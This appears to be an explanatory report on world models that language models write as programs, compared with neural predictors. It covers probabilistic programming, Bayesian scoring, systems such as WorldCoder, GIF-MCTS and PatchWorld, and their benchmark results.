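# World models that language models write as programs, compared with neural predictors

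## What is a world model written as a program?

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, given the environment's state and an action. The state describes the environment at one moment, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the stock in a warehouse, and the action is what an agent does at that moment. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes models in general as stand-ins that respond as the system under study would, such as laboratory mice and scale models of dams.

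The best-known world models in AI are neural predictors, which are neural networks trained to predict the next state or observation directly. They store their knowledge in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, which are neural networks trained on text and source code, to write world models as computer programs. These programs are called code world models. They are ordinary software, so a person can read, run or edit them.

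Mathematically, a world model is a function that takes a state s and an action a. If the environment is deterministic, meaning that nothing depends on chance, the function returns one next state, s′ = f(s, a). Otherwise, it returns a probability distribution over possible next states, p(s′ | s, a). *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts from the general form, then considers only environments where the deterministic form is enough. A transition is one recorded step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. Many environments also have a hidden state, which the agent can't observe and must infer, such as the other players' cards in poker. A model of poker therefore also needs a function that turns the full state into what one player can see.

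The survey *World Models* (2026) says a model's form should be simple enough to simulate and rich enough to support effective action, so the model need not copy everything.

### The tank example

Take a water tank whose level is 1, 2 or 3, where 3 is a permanent overflow. The tank starts at level 1 with the drain closed, and in each step the level rises to 2 with probability 0.5. At level 2 a controller opens the drain, which lowers the level to 1 with probability 0.999. With probability 0.001 the drain jams for that step. The tank then overflows with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays at level 2. In Python:

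```python
from random import random

def flip(p):                      # True with probability p
    return random() < p

def step(level, p_jam=0.001):
    if level == 1:                # drain closed
        return 2 if flip(0.5) else 1
    if level == 2:                # controller opens the drain
        if flip(p_jam):           # drain jams for this step
            return 3 if flip(0.5) else 2
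        return 1
    return 3                      # overflow is permanent
```

The controller's rule fixes the action at each level, so the function doesn't need the action as an argument. To compare different controllers, a programmer would add an argument for the drain's position and would then have to specify what happens at level 2 with the drain closed.

One call to `step(2)` returns one possible next level, nearly always 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch of the code gives the full distribution. For example, an overflow from level 2 requires a jam and then an unlucky flip, so its probability is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

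| Level now | Next level is 1 | Next level is 2 | Next level is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### What a planner does with the model

A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by trying them out in the world model. It gives the model the current state and a candidate action, takes the predicted next state, and feeds that back in with the next action. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that scores a sequence of actions by how far the last predicted state is from the goal, then revises the sequence and scores it again. For games, Dainese and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, as do Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). This method builds a tree of possible moves and runs more simulations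 on the branches that have scored well so far.

When outcomes depend on chance, a planner has to average over many rollouts or work with the probabilities directly. The choice can matter when an outcome is rare. In the tank example, a thousand simulated visits to level 2 produce an average of 0.5 overflows, so two controllers could differ greatly in safety and still look the same after a few hundred rollouts.

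A planner also inherits the mistakes of its model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) show that if a predictor errs with probability ε at each step, a rollout of t steps is wholly correct with probability of about (1 − ε)^t. With a 1 per cent chance of error per step, that is 82 per cent for 20 steps and 37 per cent for 100. A program with the right rules does not accumulate error in this way, but a wrong rule causes the same mistake every time it applies, and a planner that searches widely may well find the states where it does.

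### Weights or source code

Schwoebel and colleagues sort world models into two "species", learned networks and readable programs. They say the networks need millions of environment steps or internet-scale video, accumulate errors over a rollout, and have rules that nobody can inspect or edit. Several of them work at Quome, the company that makes the program-writing framework presented in the paper, so they have an interest in the comparison. But an academic survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinction. Li, Wang and colleagues say trained models have high fidelity but are hard to verify. They say anyone can replay and verify a program's predictions, but someone has to produce a new program for each environment, and the method works only where code can express the environment's rules. They think code can express game rules and software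 interfaces, but not everyday common sense. Schwoebel and colleagues likewise leave environments made of raw pixels to learned models.

Li and colleagues also distinguish two ways to use a language model. It can serve as the world model itself, generating the next state from a user's description of a state and an action, which requires running the network for every prediction. Or it can write the world model as a program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. In the tank example, the first approach means querying the network each time to predict what happens when the drain opens at level 2, and a user would have to estimate the network's jam probability from its outputs. With the second approach, the jam probability is written in the code.

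*Knowledge as Code* (2026) contrasts programs with neural networks by how each can be checked. Querying a network shows what its weights encode, but not whether the world matches it. Code can include tests that anyone can rerun on the same program a year later. But a test compares the program with the world only where someone has recorded what happened.

The programs vary in size. Dainese and colleagues ask for a Python class with one central function, `step()`, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Lehrach and colleagues need the program to specify more for games: which moves are legal, what each player observes, how chance events such as dice rolls turn out, and what reward each player receives. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the program is a whole Python codebase that encodes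 the agent's current hypothesis about an unfamiliar game.

All of these programs can be called hypotheses, because the language model may have guessed wrong. Researchers therefore set an acceptance test, a check that a program must pass before use. Usually the program has to reproduce sampled transitions, and the share it predicts correctly is its transition accuracy. Schwoebel and colleagues' framework instead accepts a program if it runs without breaking declared invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. A second language model can add a critique. They call such a program "verified", but say that this does not prove it equal to the true dynamics. In the tank, "the level is always 1, 2 or 3" is a reasonable invariant, but a program can satisfy it whether its drain never jams or jams half the time.

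A world model can also have readable state without readable rules. *PlayGen2* (2026), a system for generating playable game worlds, keeps an explicit three-dimensional record of the world, but a trained network updates that record at each step, so it is a neural predictor by the definitions used here.

### Sampling and observing

The function `flip` draws a value at random, which almost any programming language can do. A probabilistic program can also be conditioned on data. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, calls these two operations by their usual names, *sample* and *observe*. A sample statement draws a value from a distribution. An observe statement records that some quantity took a particular value, which changes the probabilities of everything that could have led to it. Van de Meent and colleagues distinguish probabilistic programming languages from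 languages for stochastic simulation, which can only sample.

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) gives a two-line example, a program that throws two dice and observes that they add up to 8. Before the observation, the first die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6. Afterwards, only five of the 36 combinations remain, so the first die cannot show 1, and each number from 2 to 6 has probability one fifth. The crudest way to compute this is to run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the observation, which in this example is 31 of every 36 runs on average. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for its simplicity, in an early system where a language model translates English sentences into probabilistic programs. More efficient methods keep runs and weight each one by the probability it gives to the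 data.

The same operations let the tank program learn from a record. Suppose an engineer is unsure how often the drain jams and considers two values equally likely, 0.001 and 0.1. She then watches one step that starts at level 2, and the level stays at 2. In a schematic probabilistic language:

```python
p_jam = sample([0.001, 0.1])      # one half each
observe(step(2, p_jam) == 2)      # the level stayed at 2
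```

The prior is what she believed before looking, which was one half for each value. The likelihood is the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. The level stays at 2 only if the drain jams and the tank then does not overflow, so the likelihood is 0.0005 for the value 0.001 and 0.05 for the value 0.1. The average of these likelihoods, weighted by the prior, is 0.02525. This is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observation under the program as a whole. The posterior is what she should believe after looking. By Bayes' rule, it is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the marginal likelihood, which gives about 1 per cent for 0.001 and 99 per cent for 0.1.

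If the drain had worked, the likelihoods would have been 0.999 and 0.9, and the posterior for 0.001 would have risen only from 50 to about 53 per cent. A step without a fault therefore gives very little information about how often a rare fault occurs. Researchers can also use the marginal likelihood to compare two programs by how probable each made the same records.

This simple form of Bayes' rule is enough for the tank because the tank's levels are discrete. With continuous quantities, any exact value has probability zero, and the rules that popular languages apply can give wrong answers. Saad gives the example of a number drawn from the standard normal distribution whose square is observed to be 4. The number must be 2 or −2, each with probability one half. One tempting way of mixing probabilities and densities gives each a "probability" of 2, for a total of 4.

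### Three uses of "code world model"

In this report, the phrase means a program that simulates an environment. Dainese and colleagues used it this way in 2024, and they credit the group that built the WorldCoder system with arriving at the idea independently. Lehrach and colleagues use the phrase in the same sense.

Meta's AI research group used the name "code world model" for something else. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned, among other things, to predict what Python code does when it runs. Its training data include traces of more than 120 million functions. In each trace, the observation is the set of local variables, the action is a line of Python, and the next observation is the variables after that line has run. Meta's model is therefore a neural predictor whose environment is the Python interpreter and whose knowledge of how code behaves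 is stored in its weights. Li and colleagues accordingly group it with trained networks.

A third use comes from video generation. In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and edits software on its own) keeps the state and rules of a game world in code. A small compiler turns the state into a rough video of positions, poses and camera movement, which a video model uses to generate realistic frames. The motivating example is a player who assassinates a city's ruler and leaves. The code has to work out the consequences while the city is off screen, which video models struggle to do. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) collects several systems that divide the work this way, and *PlayGen2* calls them a "rapidly growing branch". They overlap with the first use because a program simulates the world. But a network produces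 what the viewer sees, so testing the code doesn't check the pictures. The agent can also rewrite the rules while the world runs, after which earlier checks no longer cover the program in use.

### Why safety researchers care

People can examine a program in the first sense before they rely on it. Engineers can test it against records, and a reader who finds the figure 0.001 in the tank program can ask where it came from. Model checkers can also use exhaustive or symbolic methods to compute whether, or with what probability, the program satisfies a stated property. For instance, they can calculate without simulation that a tank starting at level 1 overflows within two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025. People can test a neural predictor too, but its weights contain no line that corresponds to the drain. Programs therefore appeal to researchers in programmes such as guaranteed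 safe AI and Scientist AI, who want an explicit model of the world against which to judge what an AI system does. Even for board and card games, Lehrach and colleagues call this advantage "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". If the language model had left the jam out of the tank program, a model checker would prove that the tank never overflows, even though the real tank could.

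## How does a language model write a simulator, and how is one program chosen?

A language model drafts a simulator and then revises it repeatedly, because researchers do not expect the first draft to be correct. An ordinary interpreter runs each draft on recorded transitions, and the language model is given the program's wrong predictions to guide the next revision. Two systems from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, established this method. Later systems have mostly changed which records the language model is given and when a revision replaces the old program.

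### The loop

A prompt can contain a description of the environment in words, some recorded transitions, and an interface that the program must implement. Dainese and colleagues adapt their descriptions from the user documentation of Gymnasium, a library of standard environments for reinforcement learning (training agents by reward). Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, give the language model no rules in words. They show it seven transitions, picked at random from the agent's experience so far, each with a line describing the change, such as "Nothing happened". Their interface is a Python template with an empty function, `transition(state, action)`, and ready-made classes for the objects. The template itself provides quite a lot of information, since it has classes for lava and balls even when the agent's room contains neither.

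The interpreter then runs the draft on all the recorded transitions, including those left out of the prompt. A draft can fail by crashing or by predicting the wrong next state. In WorldCoder, the next prompt contains the faulty program, a few transitions that it predicts correctly, and one that it gets wrong, with the program's output or error message next to the correct state. WorldCoder also has the model explain why the code and the environment differ, and shorten the program if it has grown too long. In one example from the paper, the draft has only a placeholder comment where the code for turning should be. In the recorded transition, "turn left" changes the agent's direction, but the program returns the old direction.

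WorldCoder revises until the program reproduces every recorded transition and meets a second constraint, explained below. GIF-MCTS stops when a program reproduces every recorded transition or when it has used up its budget of language model calls. If the budget runs out first, it returns the best program so far, so a planner may use a program that is known to get some recorded transitions wrong.

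### Many programs fit the same records

Even a perfect score on the records does not settle which program is right, because the records cover only some states and actions. Suppose an agent has taken four rides in a lift:

| Floor | Button | Next floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 2 |
| 2 | up | 3 |
| 3 | down | 2 |
| 2 | down | 1 |

Here are two programs that a language model might write:

```python
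def step_a(floor, button):
    return floor + 1 if button == "up" else floor - 1

def step_b(floor, button):
    if button == "up":
        return min(floor + 1, 3)   # 3 is the top floor
    return max(floor - 1, 1)       # 1 is the bottom floor
```

`step_a` and `step_b` both reproduce all four transitions, so both have a transition accuracy of 100 per cent. They differ on pressing "up" on floor 3, where `step_a` predicts floor 4 and `step_b` predicts floor 3, and on pressing "down" on floor 1. Even if the building were known to have exactly three floors, nine functions would fit the four transitions, because each of the two untried presses could lead to any of the three floors.

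Many different programs can also reproduce the same real records. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchWorld* that these programs range from lookup tables to compact systems of rules. Tang and colleagues print a long program that WorldCoder wrote for AlfWorld, a simulated household. The program's branch for heating food calls an empty function, so it returns no state. The program can therefore reproduce every recorded transition only if the record contains no attempt to heat anything.

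Because the data fit both programs equally well, the choice between them has to depend on something else. It can depend on the language model's prior, meaning what the model learned in training about how lifts, doors and games usually work. This prior favours `step_b`, since real lifts stop at the top. A preference for short programs favours `step_a`. That preference helps rule out lookup tables, which grow with every record, but it also favours programs that leave out exceptions, which often matter most in safety work. WorldCoder applies it only weakly, by asking the language model to shorten long code. A modeller could also keep both programs and weight them by their probability.

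An experiment is more reliable than any of these preferences. Pressing "up" once on floor 3 would show which of the two predictions is right for that press. But experiments use up actions, and most experiments in a large environment reveal nothing new, so an agent needs a way to pick useful ones.

### WorldCoder: choosing the program that promises success

WorldCoder picks its experiments by putting two constraints on the program. The first, which Tang and colleagues call "fit data", requires the program to reproduce every recorded transition, including the reward and whether the episode ended. The second, "optimism", requires the program to predict that the agent can reach its goal. Let f be the program's transition function, R its reward function and s₀ the state in which the episode starts. There must be some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that

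- sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every step i from 1 to n, and
- R gives a positive reward for the last step and marks the episode as finished.

Suppose the agent in the lift wants to reach floor 4. Only `step_a` satisfies both constraints, so the agent plans with it and presses "up" on floor 3. If the lift rises, the agent has reached its goal. If the lift doesn't move, the agent has recorded a transition that `step_a` gets wrong, and the language model has to propose another route, such as a staircase.

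More generally, a planner with an optimistic program always has a plan that the program predicts will reach the goal. If the plan fails, at least one step contradicted the program's prediction, which rules that program out. An agent that explores at random, in contrast, takes many actions whose outcomes its program already predicts correctly.

Tang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest independent set of transitions. A set is independent if, for each transition in it, some candidate program predicts that transition incorrectly and all the others correctly. With D = 20 and K = 10, the agent would need at most 220 actions.

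The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a perfect planner and a set of candidate programs that includes the true one. It also assumes that the agent always has a program that satisfies both constraints, although the language model may fail to find one. K is small only if the set of candidates is restricted. Python can express any table of outcomes, and if every table is a candidate, the outcome for each combination of state and action is independent of the rest. The bound is therefore useful only to the extent that the language model's prior favours compact rules. Even when the agent reaches the goal, its program can still be wrong about any state the agent never visited.

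In WorldCoder, the agent starts with at least ten exploratory actions. Whenever the current program violates either constraint, GPT-4 revises it. The agent then plans with the revised program, but takes a random action 5 per cent of the time. WorldCoder keeps its earlier drafts, and a separate algorithm chooses which one to revise next. It favours drafts that explain more of the data, but sometimes chooses drafts that GPT-4 has rarely revised.

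A published run shows how the constraints interact. In UnlockPickup, a task from the Minigrid collection of small grid worlds, the agent must get past a locked door and pick up a box. Its first random actions only turned it on the spot, so the records supported only rules for turning. To satisfy the optimism constraint, GPT-4 guessed how moving forward works, and its guess let the agent walk through a locked door. The agent tried this and failed, so GPT-4 added a rule that locked doors block the way. GPT-4 then guessed that an agent picks up a key by standing on it, which is true in many games but not in this one. After the agent failed again, GPT-4 wrote the correct rule, that the agent picks up the object in front of it. Later it worked out that the agent can't pick up the box while carrying the key. All these guesses came from the prior, and the agent discovered that several were wrong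 by acting on them.

The whole run took no more than 100 actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural networks by reward, had not solved the task after 300 million actions. WorldCoder without the optimism constraint also failed to solve it. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its program during the first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. In AlfWorld, WorldCoder typically needed about 20 exploratory steps before its first reward, and without optimism it earned no reward on any of the tasks. Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent.

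These comparisons measure the effect of GPT-4's prior knowledge as well as the effect of writing a program. PPO starts with no information about what a key is. Tang and colleagues say that GPT-4's familiarity with Sokoban is almost surely an important reason for the fast learning, but they offer two pieces of evidence that familiarity isn't enough. ReAct, a method that prompts a language model to reason in words before each action, solved only 15 per cent of basic Sokoban levels. WorldCoder also learned a version of Sokoban with an unusual rule, in which teleportation gates stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about $15, to write the Sokoban program. It could then choose any number of actions without further calls to the language model, whereas ReAct needs a call for every action.

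The optimism constraint suits environments where a failed plan does little harm. Among programs that fit the data equally well, it selects one that predicts success, and the agent discovers any mistake by acting on that prediction. An engineer checking whether a plan is safe before anyone tries it would need the opposite rule, keeping programs that predict the plan will fail.

### GIF-MCTS: searching a tree of programs

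GIF-MCTS ("Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search") writes the program using a search method common in game-playing programs. Dainese and colleagues designed it for a setting where the records are fixed in advance and the agent can't run experiments. The optimism constraint therefore has no role, and the only difficulty is finding a program that fits the records.

Every node in the tree holds a complete program, divided into a settled beginning and a provisional remainder. Each step down the tree settles two more lines. At a node, the search can choose among three actions:

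- *Generate* gives the language model only the settled lines and asks it to write the rest afresh.
- *Improve* gives it the whole program and one wrong prediction, and asks it to explain the mistake and correct the logic.
- *Fix* gives it a program that crashed, along with the error message.

The search runs each new program on the records. For every transition, the program gets a third of a point each for correctly predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. Its accuracy is the average score over all transitions. This is more lenient than counting only fully correct transitions. In an environment where rewards are nearly always zero and episodes rarely end, a program could get every next state wrong and still score close to 0.67.

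When the search chooses which branch to extend, it adds a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The standard formula gives each branch a score of q + c√(2 ln N / n), where q is the branch's average score, N is the number of visits to the parent node, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets the size of the bonus. If c = 0.1 and the parent has 11 visits, a branch with an average of 0.6 after ten visits scores 0.67, and a branch with an average of 0.5 after one visit scores 0.72, so the search extends the second branch despite its lower average. Dainese and colleagues adjust the formula to balance the three types of action. They also give a crashed program a temporary score, because its true score of zero would make the search abandon good logic over a typing error. The language model then gets up to three attempts to fix the program.

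Dainese and colleagues tested the method on a new benchmark of 18 environments, taken from Gymnasium's classic control problems, physics games and simulated robots. For most environments they recorded ten episodes of at most 100 steps, half of them equivalent to random behaviour and half moderately successful. A planner then used the best program to act in the real environment. Its reward was normalised so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the same planner using the true environment as its model. They also re-implemented WorldCoder's revision procedure for comparison.

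| Language model and calls | Method | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

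GIF-MCTS scored highest in every column, but some of the margins are small. With GPT-4 Turbo on discrete actions, the accuracies differ by 0.04, with errors of 0.08 and 0.09, and come from a single run. The re-implementation also follows an early version of WorldCoder, and the benchmark does not let WorldCoder run the experiments it was designed to run. A test on 1,000 competition-level programming problems, with 20 programs per problem from Llama 3, compares the two search strategies more cleanly. Independent attempts solved 23.2 per cent of the problems, WorldCoder's procedure 25.1 per cent and GIF-MCTS 28.3 per cent. Dainese and colleagues credit the *generate* action, which produces more varied programs than repeatedly revising complete ones. Performance fell when they removed it.

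The method largely failed on continuous actions, where an agent chooses quantities such as the force on a joint. Llama 3 could not write a runnable program for the two hardest environments, both simulated humanoids. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one for every environment, but its programs' average accuracy on the continuous tasks was only 0.40. Dainese and colleagues got better returns on these tasks by training a policy directly on the same records with an established reinforcement learning method. The programs compared favourably with that method on tasks with discrete actions.

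The planning returns were also lower than the accuracies in every case. Dainese and colleagues say that the programs often mispredicted how episodes end. Few records contain an ending, and even fewer contain a successful one, so a program can get endings wrong and lose almost no accuracy. But it then predicts no reward for the planner to work toward. Results from a simplified version of *Read to Fight Monsters*, a grid game in which a manual explains which item defeats which monster, show that a program's few remaining errors can greatly affect the return. With 10 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS reached an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of 0.31. With 50 calls, both were 1.00. WorldCoder's procedure, with 50 calls, reached an accuracy of 0.64 and a return of −0.06, no better than random play.

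### PatchWorld and other newer systems

Dainese and colleagues ran their experiments in April and May 2024. Language models have since become much better at programming, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Newer systems have also changed the task. According to Li and colleagues, AutoWebWorld models websites as finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and explicit rules for moving between them. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) supplies general abstractions such as "move to" in advance, and has the language model write only the detailed Python model that connects them to a particular game.

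PatchWorld changes how the loop selects its evidence and accepts revisions. Bai and colleagues work with seven text environments, including household tasks, an online shop and the word game Wordle. The records contain only what the agent read and did, not the underlying state. Each program therefore maintains a summary of the state, called a belief. The program predicts how an action changes the belief, uses the result to predict the text the agent will read, and corrects the belief once the real text arrives.

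For the first prompt, PatchWorld selects transitions by contrast. It replaces specific objects with types, so "take mug 1 from shelf 2" becomes "take OBJ from RECEPTACLE", and groups the transitions by type of action and type of outcome, such as a successful change or an invalid attempt. It keeps at most five transitions from each group and picks from the action types in turn, up to 60 transitions in total. The language model sees the same action succeed in one case and fail in another, and has to write the condition that separates them. A random sample can easily miss such contrasts. In the WorldCoder prompt that Tang and colleagues print, five of the seven transitions are turns and the other two are attempts to use "toggle" that did nothing. When Bai and colleagues removed contrastive selection from PatchWorld, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell by 12.9 percentage points.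 It fell by 7.9 points when they removed the repair loop.

In each repair round, the language model receives up to 16 failures, most serious first, with a summary of the pattern behind them, and writes several candidate programs. PatchWorld replays each candidate on a whole validation set, separate from the records used for the first draft, and accepts one only if it lowers the total error there. This guards against patches that fix the displayed failures but break other cases. The displayed failures come from the same validation set, however, so the language model could still write code tailored to them, and only the final test records are new to it. The loop stops when no errors remain, no candidate improves the score or the rounds run out. In the main runs, which used Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair reduced the replay error by 78.6 per cent on average. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it reduced the error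 by only 11.8 per cent, which Bai and colleagues attribute to weaker first drafts.

Replay is an easy test because the program gets the real text after every step and can correct its belief. Bai and colleagues therefore also run the programs on their own predictions, so early mistakes affect later steps. They measure the overlap between predicted and real words from 0 to 1. Over five steps, the overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.58 for PatchWorld's more accurate variant and from 0.63 to 0.57 for WorldCoder, so PatchWorld lost most of its lead.

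The more accurate variant adds a table of texts memorised from the training records. The table raised the overlap for single steps from 0.57 to 0.69, but agents that used this variant completed 72.9 per cent of tasks, against 76.4 per cent for the plain program. Bai and colleagues conclude that a program can predict the wording better and still be a worse guide to action. The evidence from these two programs is weak because about two thirds of the gap comes from one environment, Maze. Every reported score there is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few test episodes. A neural predictor in the same comparison supports the conclusion better. It had the highest overlap, 0.85, but agents that used it completed only 63.5 per cent of tasks. On these tasks, using a poor world model was also worse than using none. A ReAct agent completed 74.4 per cent without a separate world model, but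 64.4 per cent when it chose its actions with WorldCoder's programs.

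## How do generated programs represent chance and hidden facts?

A program can't reliably pass an exact-match acceptance test if its environment is random. Suppose the water tank's record contains two steps that start at level 1, and the level rises in one and stays the same in the other. A function that always predicts the same next level from level 1 must get one of them wrong. Even the true program, `step`, reproduces both only one time in four, because it draws its answers at random. Exact matching can also give the worse of two programs a higher score. From level 2, a program that always predicts level 1 rules out an overflow, yet it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, while random draws from `step` match the real outcome 99.8 per cent of the time.

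Researchers can instead compute the probability a program gave to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose an engineer watches ten steps from level 1 and sees the level rise in six of them. A program with a rise probability of 0.5 gives that sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. A program with a rise probability of 0.9 gives it 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005. A program in which the level always rises gives it zero, and a single step without a rise would have been enough to rule that program out.

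### The posterior over programs

Bayes' rule works for whole programs as well as for single numbers such as the jam probability. Let m be a program and D the record. Then

p(m | D) = p(m) × p(D | m) / Σ p(m′) × p(D | m′),

where the sum runs over all candidate programs m′. The left side is the posterior, and p(m) is the prior, which can come from a language model's expectations or from a preference for short programs. The denominator makes the posteriors add up to 1, and it cancels when someone only wants to know how much more probable one program is than another.

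The remaining factor, p(D | m), is the marginal likelihood. If the program contains unknown numbers θ that can take any value in a range, the weighted average from the jam example becomes an integral:

p(D | m) = ∫ p(D | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ.

Averaging penalises needless flexibility. Suppose one program fixes the tank's rise probability at 0.5, while another leaves it open and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. For six rises in ten steps, the fixed program has a marginal likelihood of 0.00098 and the open program 0.00043. Setting the open program's rise probability to 0.6 would give a higher likelihood, 0.0012, but its marginal likelihood also averages over values that fit badly. With equal priors, the fixed program has a posterior probability of 69 per cent. If the level had risen in nine of the ten steps, the open program's marginal likelihood would be 0.0091, and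 the fixed program's posterior probability would be 10 per cent.

The integral is this easy only for some programs. Stanek and Murali (2026), in *Stochastic Summaries*, use marginal likelihood to rank probabilistic programs that generate tree-shaped data. They find the programs by random search, without a language model. If only one sequence of random choices could have produced an observation, its likelihood is a simple product, and the average has an exact formula, as in the tank. If several sequences could have produced it, they compute a lower bound instead. The tank would have this problem if its level could stay at 1 either because no water came in or because a leak cancelled the inflow. The sum over programs is harder than the integral, since nobody can list every program that a language model might write. Most systems therefore search for one program with a good score. They also rely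 on the score being a probability, and a later section covers cases where it is wrong or inflated.

### From a sentence to an answer

People often have only a verbal description of a situation, with no record of transitions. In the 2023 framework of Wong and colleagues, a language model translates the description into statements of a probabilistic program, and a separate algorithm does the reasoning. Some statements define how the world might be, others, such as observe statements, condition the program on a reported fact, and the rest query it for a probability. The examples cover uncertain events, family relationships, physical scenes, and people's goals and plans. They illustrate a proposal about human thought and don't measure accuracy.

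Descriptions of a situation usually leave out a lot of what matters, so Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, have a language model supply the missing parts. Their system, which uses Llama 3.1 70B, first translates the reported facts and the questions into code with placeholder functions. It then writes background knowledge in English, with a graph of which quantities depend on which, and finally a program that defines the placeholders. At the earlier stages, the language model writes several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. At the last stage, the system uses the first program that runs and returns an answer. The system has no record of outcomes for comparing programs, so the choice depends entirely on the language model's prior, and the reported facts only change the probabilities inside the chosen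 program.

One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. A study participant commented that an athlete called Ness had taken an energy drink. The language model wrote, as background, that a drink affects the match in which the athlete takes it, and the program multiplied Ness's pulling strength by 1.3. In the much simplified version below, the strengths are invented, the stronger pull wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

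```python
ness = sample([10, 8])            # strong or average, one half each
kay = sample([10, 8])
observe(wins(ness * 1.3, kay))    # Ness had the drink and beat Kay
query(ness == 10)                 # is Ness strong?
```

With the drink, even an average Ness pulls at 10.4 and beats a strong Kay. Ness was certain to win whether average or strong, so the answer stays at 50 per cent. Without the multiplier, the same win would raise it to 75 per cent. The program also gives consistent answers to related questions. The chance that Ness wins a rematch without a drink is 50 per cent if Ness won the first match with the drink, and 75 per cent if Ness won it unaided.

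The real programs include varying effort as well as strength. Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with people's, using short accounts of tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with eight questions about each. In one experiment, 78 people read descriptions that spelled out how strength and effort determine the result. In another, 80 people read vaguer descriptions. In a third, 20 people wrote comments that introduced new facts, such as injuries, and 20 others judged the matches with those comments included. The researchers also had Llama answer the questions without a program, both directly and after reasoning in words.

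The programs' answers generally matched the participants' answers about as closely as one random half of the participants matched the other. Llama's own answers matched less closely, especially in the third experiment, where the facts were least predictable. In the biathlon, however, the programs and Llama matched people about equally well. Wong and colleagues noticed that Llama's answers sometimes changed too much after a surprising result, for example by reversing a judgment about two runners after one loss. A program's estimate takes into account both that loss and everything else the program has conditioned on.

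The comparison has a few weaknesses. The participants disagreed a good deal, so their agreement with one another is an easy standard to meet. Wong and colleagues did not test newer models trained to reason at length, which they expect to do better both alone and when writing programs. The main weakness is that the comparison measured agreement with people rather than accuracy. Nobody measured whether an energy drink adds 30 per cent to an athlete's pull. The programs also made mistakes about timing. One comment said that a pulled shoulder would limit an athlete from then on, and the programs often got such timing wrong until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after". A program with this mistake still runs, so it passes the system's last check.

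Inference also adds computation because the system uses rejection sampling, which discards every run that contradicts the facts. If a story reports ten matches that could each have gone either way, only about one run in a thousand agrees with all ten. Wong and colleagues therefore used 500 samples per question in their third experiment, instead of 1,000. Their answers are estimates with sampling error, and other algorithms waste fewer runs but are usually approximate too.

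### Learning what the agent cannot see

An agent that acts on what it infers needs a model of its own observations. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent never sees the full state. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, have a language model write four short programs for such a problem:

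- the initial state distribution, which gives the probability of each possible starting situation;
- the transition model, which gives the probabilities of the next state;
- the observation model, which gives the probabilities of what the agent perceives in that state;
- the reward model.

Curtis and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. The tiger's position is the hidden state, and the 0.85 is part of the observation model. If both doors are equally likely at first, one growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 85 per cent. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97 per cent. In larger problems, they approximate this calculation with a particle filter,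 which tracks a limited number of guesses about the state and keeps those that fit the observations.

Curtis and colleagues score the programs by coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which a program gives a probability above zero. To estimate coverage, they run the program and count a recorded outcome as a failure if the program never produces it. They then show the language model examples of recorded outcomes that its program missed, alongside outcomes it did produce, and the model revises the program. They also tried scoring programs by the distance between the predicted and recorded distributions, but found that those scores led to more overfitting and were harder for the language model to interpret.

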